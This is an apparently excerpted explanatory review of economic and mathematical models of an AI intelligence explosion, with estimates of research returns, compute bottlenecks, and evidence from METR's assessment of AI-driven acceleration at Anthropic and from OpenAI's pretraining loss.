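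- The gains from all the rounds must add up to infinity, even if each gain is smaller than the last.

Both conditions must hold, however strongly one of them is met. If the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies capability by 2^A, an enormous and rapidly increasing factor, there is no singularity, because the rounds do not shrink fast enough for their total time to be finite. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, there is a singularity even if each round adds only 1/n to capability. Ord concludes that a strong feedback loop normally produces growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

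Generation time is easy to confuse with doubling time. If three successive three-month rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from three months to about three weeks. The generation time is still three months, so capability cannot become infinite in a finite time.

### What months-long training runs imply

Suppose that training runs in the p = 1.2 example take three months, and that improvements affect the pace of research only when a new model arrives. After 4.5 years, A is about 1,600 instead of 5.6 billion. After five years, when the original curve has passed its singularity, A is about 8,300. Growth still accelerates, since the first round raises capability by 27% and the twentieth by 140%, but A no longer becomes infinite in a finite time.

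A separate model by the mathematician Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), supports the point about delay. He assumes in the main scenarios that an improvement takes half a year to make later research more productive. More compute or more researchers can speed up a self-amplifying process only up to a limit, because the effects of an improvement can multiply by no more than a fixed factor in each cycle. Developers can go beyond that limit only by shortening the cycle.

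A delay of months does not rule out a fast takeoff. In Burtsev's most explosive scenario, AI goes from human-level to superhuman in less than half a year, compared with 72 years without feedback. However, Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so the scenario does not show that such a takeoff is likely.

AI could also shorten the cycle itself, for example by finding ways to train models faster. Some loops are already very short. An agent can take only seconds to rewrite the software that connects a model to its tools. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes, because they affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, by contrast, might take decades. He thinks developers could cut many of these times substantially but that each has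 some minimum.

The minimum length of a round matters a great deal. Suppose the first round takes three months, every round improves capability by 10%, and each is 10% shorter than the last. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds would finish within 30 months. If no round can take less than a month, growth settles at about threefold a year, the same as in the p = 1 example. If the minimum is a day, capability ends up doubling about every week. Neither minimum allows a singularity, but society could plan far more easily for growth under the one-month minimum.

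Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion could plausibly follow a sequence like this. Progress starts at a steady human pace and accelerates as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can get no shorter, progress continues at a much faster but steady pace, then levels off as capability nears a ceiling.

### Where the equation stops working

Hardly anyone who uses these models expects capability to become infinite. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009) lists nine meanings of the term and notes that "few, if any" consider infinite progress plausible. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to slow growth long before a singularity, turning the curve into an S-shape. For example, several researchers found that a hyperbola fitted the history of world population well and implied an infinite population at a future date, but actual numbers have fallen below the curve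 since 1970.

Sandberg argues that a model with a singularity can accurately describe the present or the near future without holding for ever, though he says economists often choose their equations to exclude singularities. The population curve eventually failed, but it described a real acceleration. Similarly, if a ceiling in the p = 1.2 example stopped progress abruptly at a million times the starting level, the equation would be accurate for the first 4.3 of its 4.55 years.

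Progress might also stop much earlier. Ord lists several possible ceilings below the limits of intelligence itself, including the best that silicon chips can do, the best that neural networks can do, and a shortage of training data on subjects that people cannot easily put into words. A weak starting system might stall before reaching any of them. Different explosions could therefore end at very different levels, and the final system would not necessarily be a perfect reasoner.

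In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in finite time. By that definition, one may never happen, even if AI compresses decades of progress into a few months. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for a much weaker condition, in which progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and chips.

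### What measurements can and cannot show

Some measures of capability can become infinite without anything remarkable happening. If a system makes an error every hundred hours, then every thousand, and finally makes none, its average time between errors becomes infinite, but its reliability has only reached 100%. Ord warns that METR's widely used "time horizon" has a similar weakness. It measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks of that kind, but the system could still lack creativity or the ability to learn continually.

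The choice of scale, which was a problem for Chalmers's argument, matters less for a singularity than for acceleration. Doubly exponential growth in capability becomes ordinary exponential growth if researchers plot the logarithm of capability. But if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two scales cannot create or remove a singularity.

It is much harder to tell in advance whether a singularity is coming. Suppose that capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This could be the start of hyperbolic growth, but if the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, capability would increase about 310-fold in a year and never become infinite. Whether there is a singularity depends on the whole future course of the process, so measurements over a limited period cannot show whether one will occur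 without strong assumptions about the equation. Cunningham and colleagues add that the strength of the feedback is likely to change.

Ord still considers accelerating returns evidence for an explosion, but he thinks researchers should also track how the returns are changing and how far the loop can shorten. He suggests that governments require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. He also warns against treating the absence of a singularity as a sign of safety. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

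## Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

Automated research can keep accelerating only if research effort grows fast enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. Most attempts to predict a software intelligence explosion rely on economists' standard model of these two effects.

### The model, step by step

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Chan and colleagues write a version for AI:

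rate of improvement = c × E^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software, which in practice usually means its algorithmic efficiency. E is the amount of research labor, and c is a constant. Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because research drives growth inside it, but growth lasts only if something outside it, such as a rising population, keeps adding researchers.

As in the previous section, the exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and the exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Economists usually set λ below 1. At λ = 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only 1.52 times as fast.

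With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β, which is 1.41 if β is 0.5. A company with these values of λ and β would need 78% more researchers after every doubling to keep A growing at the same percentage rate.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E doubles whenever A does. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.52 because there are more researchers, and divides it by 1.41 because the research gets harder. The growth rate therefore rises by 7%, and the next doubling takes 7% less time. If β were 0.7, the growth rate would fall by about 7% with each doubling, and progress would keep slowing.

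Researchers compare λ and β using the returns to research, r = λ/β, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The growth exponent from the previous section is p = 1 + λ − β. Both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β, but they usually differ. In this example r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is still 1.2 but p is only 1.05, so progress accelerates half as strongly with each doubling. Some writers use r for both quantities, but below it always means λ/β.

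Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. As long as software improves at a steady percentage rate, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.4 times, r is 1.4.

### Harder ideas do not settle the question

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that research productivity had fallen in field after field, including computer chips, farming and drug development, so that keeping up the same rate of progress took far more research than before. Thorstad's figure of 18 times as much research for each doubling of chip capacity comes from their work.

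This history shows that β is above zero, so progress would slow if the number of human researchers stayed fixed. But r can still be above 1 when ideas are getting much harder to find. Chip capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, which implies an r of about 5. That figure does not apply to AI because, as Chan and colleagues note, Bloom's team measured research in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people, whereas a software explosion has to work with extra labor alone.

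The main estimates for AI itself come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers, and output by earlier estimates of how fast training had become more efficient. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for acceleration. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for the other two fields start at 0.73 and 0.38, so they include a marked slowdown.

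Ho and Whitfill have serious doubts about these numbers. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from neighbouring fields. Language models, for instance, connect their layers using a method that draws heavily on computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for output, so they had to assume that software improved at a constant pace.

They therefore tried a second approach, using OpenAI's spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending doubled about 1.9 times a year, staff about 1.2 times, and efficiency 1.6 times. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, in line with its share of the research budget, r is about 0.96. This approach has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the academic research that OpenAI benefits from. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

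### Ten times faster in 17 months

In a supplement to their September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues calculate what such values would mean after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, as it has recently, the first nine take 17 months in total. By then, the progress that now takes a year would take about five weeks.

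The calculation ignores any shortage of compute or data. It also uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That would require researchers never to get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such a value unrealistic, but they hope the ratio r is more reliable than either of its parts.

But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, not on their ratio, r. If λ is 0.6 and r stays the same, β is 0.43, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months instead of 17. It also requires 20 doublings of efficiency, roughly a millionfold improvement rather than the few hundredfold in the original calculation, so the returns would have to hold up over a far longer stretch of research.

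The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and the switch to automated researchers could itself bring a large jump. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives a workforce of about 20 million, or between 2 million and 200 million with a tenfold margin of error either way. Leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

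### How big the explosion would be

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimate how much software progress would speed up if a company replaced each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Simple economic models and surveys of AI researchers gave speed-ups of 10 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

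Their median estimate for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They reached it by making several adjustments to a single estimate from computer vision.

| Consideration | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes AI researchers more capable, not just more numerous | 2.8 |
| The estimate omits improvements made after pretraining | 4 |
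| Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Some past gains came from working at ever larger hardware scales | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by the time AI can do all the research | 1.2 |

Each of these steps is a judgment, and several are large. Without the doubling for more capable researchers, for example, the final figure would be about 0.6. Adjusting for capability is reasonable because, as Ho and Whitfill point out, unlimited copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would hardly change the world. But nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one much cleverer researcher is worth.

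Forethought's median values give a growth exponent of 1.05, so each doubling of software raises the speed of progress by only 3.5%, compared with 31% in Chan and colleagues' calculation. So in the median case, most of the speed comes from the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden also assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. It starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, after which progress slows.

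Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with different values from these ranges. At least three years of AI progress took place within one year in about 60% of runs, and at least ten years of progress did in about 20%. At least three years of progress took place within four months in about 40% of runs, and at least ten years did in about 10%. They put little trust in the exact numbers. They conclude more broadly that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as before and might be ten times as fast, but not 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

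These figures refer to overall AI progress. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software and half to growing compute, so if the chips stay fixed, three years' worth of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress. On this measure, the tenfold pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation would be about fivefold.

### Has AI research passed the threshold?

These models describe a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback was already strong enough in 2026, when AI did part of it. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three factors, and the product must exceed 1:

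1 × e × 6.5 > 1

| Factor | Meaning | How well it is known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | Both grew about threefold a year in older data, but estimates of efficiency growth run from threefold to tenfold |
| e | Proportional rise in research productivity from one more point of AI capability | Almost no direct evidence |
| 6.5 | Points of capability gained when efficiency rises 2.72-fold | The best measured, if a better algorithm is worth the same as more compute |

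Capability here means a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. The condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one extra point must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

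To see why 15% is the threshold, suppose algorithmic efficiency improves by 10%. The next model scores about 0.6 points higher. If each point raises research effort by slightly over 15%, effort rises by 10%, which produces another 10% gain in efficiency, and the process sustains itself.

Cunningham and colleagues then estimate e from experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. At that rate, an initial 10% improvement leads to a further 5.5%, then 3%, and the gains keep shrinking. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over the same 16 points.

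The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions and covers only their labor, which is one input to research. They were also describing a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even so, the conclusion that AI was below the threshold is less certain than it looks. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as one estimate suggests, the first factor rises from 1 to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7% per point, which is less than 9%. But research effort has probably been growing faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months.

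Cunningham and colleagues also expect e to be rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current value. They conclude that the feedback was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration but was getting stronger. The next section covers a newer study, METR's November study of Anthropic.

Burtsev derives almost the same threshold, expressed as a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the boost that an improvement gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. In this model, a larger budget speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so fast progress doesn't prove self-amplification. Because companies also learn from each other, the industry as a whole could be above the threshold even if each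 company by itself is below it.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers test most of their ideas about AI by training models, which requires chips. In a software explosion the number of chips is fixed, so millions of AI systems doing research would have to share the chips that thousands of people use now. If the number of experiments has to grow in proportion to the number of ideas, most of the new researchers would add little.

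Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor can replace compute, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers can make up for missing compute by choosing and designing experiments better. If it is below 1, the scarcer input sets the limit. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so they could see how strongly the companies shifted towards it.

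Two ways of measuring compute gave opposite results. Measuring it directly gave an elasticity of substitution between labor and compute of 2.58, which means labor could easily replace compute. But larger models may need larger experiments. Counting the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its biggest models gave an elasticity of −0.10, statistically no different from zero. If that estimate is right, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more experiments.

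If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition that λ be greater than β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires that ideas become easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set one off without help from AI. If it is exactly 1, only labor's share of research counts. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, and dividing their estimates of r by three brings them all below 1.

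The data do not show which of these cases is correct. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that one news report had suggested for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the estimate based on large experiments could be badly wrong.

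AI researchers might also learn more from small experiments. Developers already predict the performance of large models from much smaller ones, and automated researchers could become better at it. To remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model, AI systems would have to keep getting better at drawing conclusions from small experiments, since a single improvement would not be enough. More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-sized models by the same proportion.

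A compute bottleneck may still allow a large speed-up. In one example in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson treats compute and labor as mild complements, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superhuman researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights for the two inputs, the speed of progress would at most double.

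Researchers' impressions suggest that compute is a weak bottleneck. In interviews that Forethought cites, researchers thought a tenfold cut in compute would slow their progress by 40%. If compute had a weight of two-thirds and λ were 1, the same cut would slow it by nearly 80%. But people who have never worked under such a cut may misjudge its effect. Companies can also use the revenue from better AI to buy more chips, although this is slower than a software explosion.

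### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that pretraining algorithms had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large savings when training uses a lot of compute and relatively small ones when it uses little. They used these findings to challenge most estimates of software progress, which treat a better algorithm as equivalent to more compute.

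Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality above the level of compute adds nothing. With 1,000 units of compute, better algorithms help until their quality also reaches 1,000 and capability reaches a million. After that, even perfect researchers could not increase capability without more compute.

Existing estimates of r come from years when compute grew very fast, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on hardware. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and test.

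Cunningham and colleagues reply that companies may have developed algorithms for large scales because they expected more compute every year. Companies therefore had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount, though academic laboratories, which have fewer chips, already do some of this work. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have good reason to look for them too. That could keep progress going, but past rates of improvement would be a poor guide to its speed.

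### Data

Better algorithms are of limited use without suitable examples to learn from. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028, according to Chan and colleagues, and people may struggle to provide examples of superhuman skills. Researchers disagree about how important data is. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. An earlier study by Ho and others concluded that most new algorithms make better use of the data available, in which case a shortage would matter less.

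If Millidge is right, automated researchers would have to produce better data themselves. They could filter out poor examples, write new problems and build practice environments. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results. AI research partly shares this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, feedback comes from slow, expensive laboratory work.

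Progress could therefore accelerate in some abilities and not in others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the feedback to continue. AI might become superhuman at optimising its own training while improving much more slowly at work that is hard to check. It might also discover methods that carry over to the broad capabilities, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, and these could then catch up quickly.

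### Tasks AI cannot do

If AI does 90% of a research project instantly and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed, the project takes a tenth of the time, and faster AI cannot shorten it further. If AI can do 99% of the work, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold, so the speedup depends mostly on the last few tasks that people still do.

The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a training program. If two necessary procedures each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, total efficiency can at most double. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts. AI rapidly improves one component, the others come to use most of the compute, and progress slows until AI can improve those too.

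A METR experiment from July 2026 shows a related limit. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers use for speed contests. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress had almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. METR estimates that human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one narrow problem, but it suggests that current agents quickly use up the easy improvements and that running them longer does not make up for missing insight.

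A better AI model might find what its predecessor missed, so whether research keeps accelerating depends on how fast the list of difficult tasks shrinks. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, examines this with an economic model. Chan and colleagues report its finding that sufficiently fast automation could in principle cause an explosion even while some tasks remained difficult. But the model covers automated research on chips as well as software, so it does not show that software alone would be enough. There is also no good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

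### Training time

Months-long training runs limit growth, as the previous section described. Davidson and Houlden tested this effect by assuming that training time must halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Developers would then have to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making models more capable. In a typical case where progress accelerates, software would have to double six times before the pace of progress doubled, rather than the five times needed without this assumption.

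The results hardly changed, and the chance of three years of progress within one year stayed at about 57%. However, Forethought's model sets no minimum training time, and a minimum would eventually slow progress much more. Developers can avoid some of the waiting by improving a finished model through post-training, but Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much post-training can improve a model.

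### Work that cannot happen in parallel

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so researchers cannot make them all at once. The model accounts for this only in part, through λ, the exponent on the number of researchers. At λ = 0.6, a million times as many researchers would still make progress about 4,000 times as fast, and an infinite number would make progress infinitely fast. Ho and Whitfill find this implausible, because even an unlimited team of brilliant researchers would have to wait for its experiments to finish. Economists have checked the model against growth of a few percent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

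The economist Philip Trammell has proposed an alternative equation, most recently in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (2026). In the version that Ho and Whitfill describe, the current level of software limits how much progress extra research effort can bring at any moment. Suddenly adding many researchers would produce a limited amount of rapid progress, and software would then have to advance before further effort became useful. This equation is harder to estimate from past data.

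AI researchers could think faster than humans as well as being more numerous, which would give them an advantage over a larger human team. Davidson and Houlden separate the two effects in a simple economic model. Having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress 2.8 times as fast, while having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, because one mind can work through a sequence of steps without waiting for others. The advantage of thinking faster shrinks when the next step depends on an experiment that faster thinking doesn't shorten.

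### Experiments on research itself

Ho and Whitfill doubt that more analysis of the existing data would settle these disputes. They propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team discovers. Other experiments could test whether algorithms found with small models still work in large ones, although a full test would need as much compute as a leading company's biggest training run.

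Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper options. Companies could vary the amount of AI labor in such experiments instead of hiring more people. They could also ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expected little from doubling either one alone but much more from doubling both, that would be evidence for a compute bottleneck.

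## How far AI was speeding up AI research by late 2026

The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from inside Anthropic. The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which reports on an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, as well as records of training compute, headcount, AI use and algorithmic efficiency. They did not try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its AI for free for the work.

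Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. As a result, outsiders cannot check the main conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

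METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

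The uncertainty is wider than this interval, which covers only errors in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test tasks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

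Anthropic gave a lower estimate in a public document in August, saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version of the document put the figure just under two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, and also thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

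### Separating AI from other causes

Scores could rise faster for reasons other than AI doing research, such as extra compute. Anthropic was already using more compute each year before October 2025, so compute could explain the faster rise only if its growth also sped up. If training compute tripled every year both before and after the change, for example, it could explain steady progress but not a doubling of the pace. METR saw the records and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

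Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given some public support for this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, and public estimates of training compute have usually been too high. But better algorithms can come from people as well as from AI. Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers need it for experiments. More chips for experiments could therefore speed up progress even if final training runs grew no faster.

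A single lucky model could also look like an acceleration. Suppose that scores normally rise by 15 points a year and that one model scores 6 points above the trend. After a year, scores will be 21 points higher if progress continues at the old rate and 30 points higher if the rate has doubled. The two cases give the same score after about five months, so distinguishing them requires scores from later models.

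The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased systems between July and October. METR's scores for these systems made a lasting increase in the rate of progress more plausible than a single jump, though a mixture of the two is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commentator on the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fitted well.

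A change in training methods is harder to rule out. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was around when companies started using much more reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length, and well before AI agents could do much research. Another LessWrong writer, nostalgebraist, points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show only one acceleration, of about the same size, in late 2025, and it may be the same improvement in training arriving later.

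METR says that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR nevertheless guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without the extra help from AI, so that help made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The 80% is a subjective judgment based partly on non-public evidence, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on a figure.

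AI mostly helped by assisting human researchers. One of them told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. On its own, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though staff described "signs of life". METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

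### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Reasoning accelerated the progress of OpenAI's models in 2024. If their progress accelerated again as the company automated more of its research, the late-arrival explanation for Anthropic would look weaker. OpenAI published a possible sign of a second acceleration on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposes using such figures for shared safety limits.

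Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. The loss measures how badly it does so:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

OpenAI measures its models' loss on code from its own codebase that it keeps out of training. A model that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began to solve major open problems in mathematics about 0.76. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is normal, the models typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

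METR fitted two straight lines to the record of pretraining loss for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.1 would take about four and a half years at the first rate and less than eight months at the second. Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline should slow, because each further reduction in loss needs a larger multiple of compute.

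OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. *gw's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, gives a similar account, in which OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once.

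This would make the earlier period a poor baseline. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, even though they came almost three years apart. The sevenfold figure therefore compares a burst of progress with a period when OpenAI's pretraining had almost stalled.

The measurements may also be misleading. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, partly because the sample of held-out code is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, when it introduced GPT-4o in 2024. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so a model could improve without its loss per token falling. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve may look too flat in the middle years. A change in 2024 would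 not by itself explain a steep fall in 2026, but it could make the fall look steeper by comparison.

Even a perfect measurement of loss would not track capability closely. OpenAI's models improved greatly between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly moved, because the gains came from post-training and reasoning before answering, which the loss does not measure. Some of the code is also inherently unpredictable, so the loss cannot fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. OpenAI expects small reductions near this minimum to bring larger gains in ability. So a loss that falls seven times as fast does not mean capabilities are growing seven times as fast.

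### From lines of code to better models

Anthropic has published much larger numbers for its own automation. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company added to its codebase by May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack in October, staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. All of this is compatible with METR's estimate of a doubled pace, because the numbers concern different things:

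- The *share of code* is how much of the programming text comes from AI.
- *Hours saved* are the reduction in the time people need for a given piece of work.
- *Research output* is the number and value of the results that researchers produce.
- The *pace of capability* is how quickly new models become better than old ones.

When AI writes 80% of the code, people write only a fifth of it, but research speeds up less than fivefold because programming is only part of the work and AI's code takes time to request and check. Suppose a research project used to take 100 hours, 40 of them spent programming. AI takes over 80% of the programming and saves 32 hours, but people spend 8 hours giving instructions and reviewing the results. The project now takes 76 hours, so it goes 1.3 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the project would go only 1.7 times as fast.

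This calculation assumes that people keep doing the same projects. When code takes less work to write, researchers can also run experiments that used to be too much trouble, as the Anthropic researcher described. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the eightfold rise in code therefore implies that coding agents alone more than double what an individual Anthropic researcher achieves. Some of his colleagues disagree.

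In a simple version of such a model, research output is proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code doubles output. But if much of the extra code is padding or work that barely needed doing, and the useful amount has only tripled, output rises by 44%. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself says that eightfold is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

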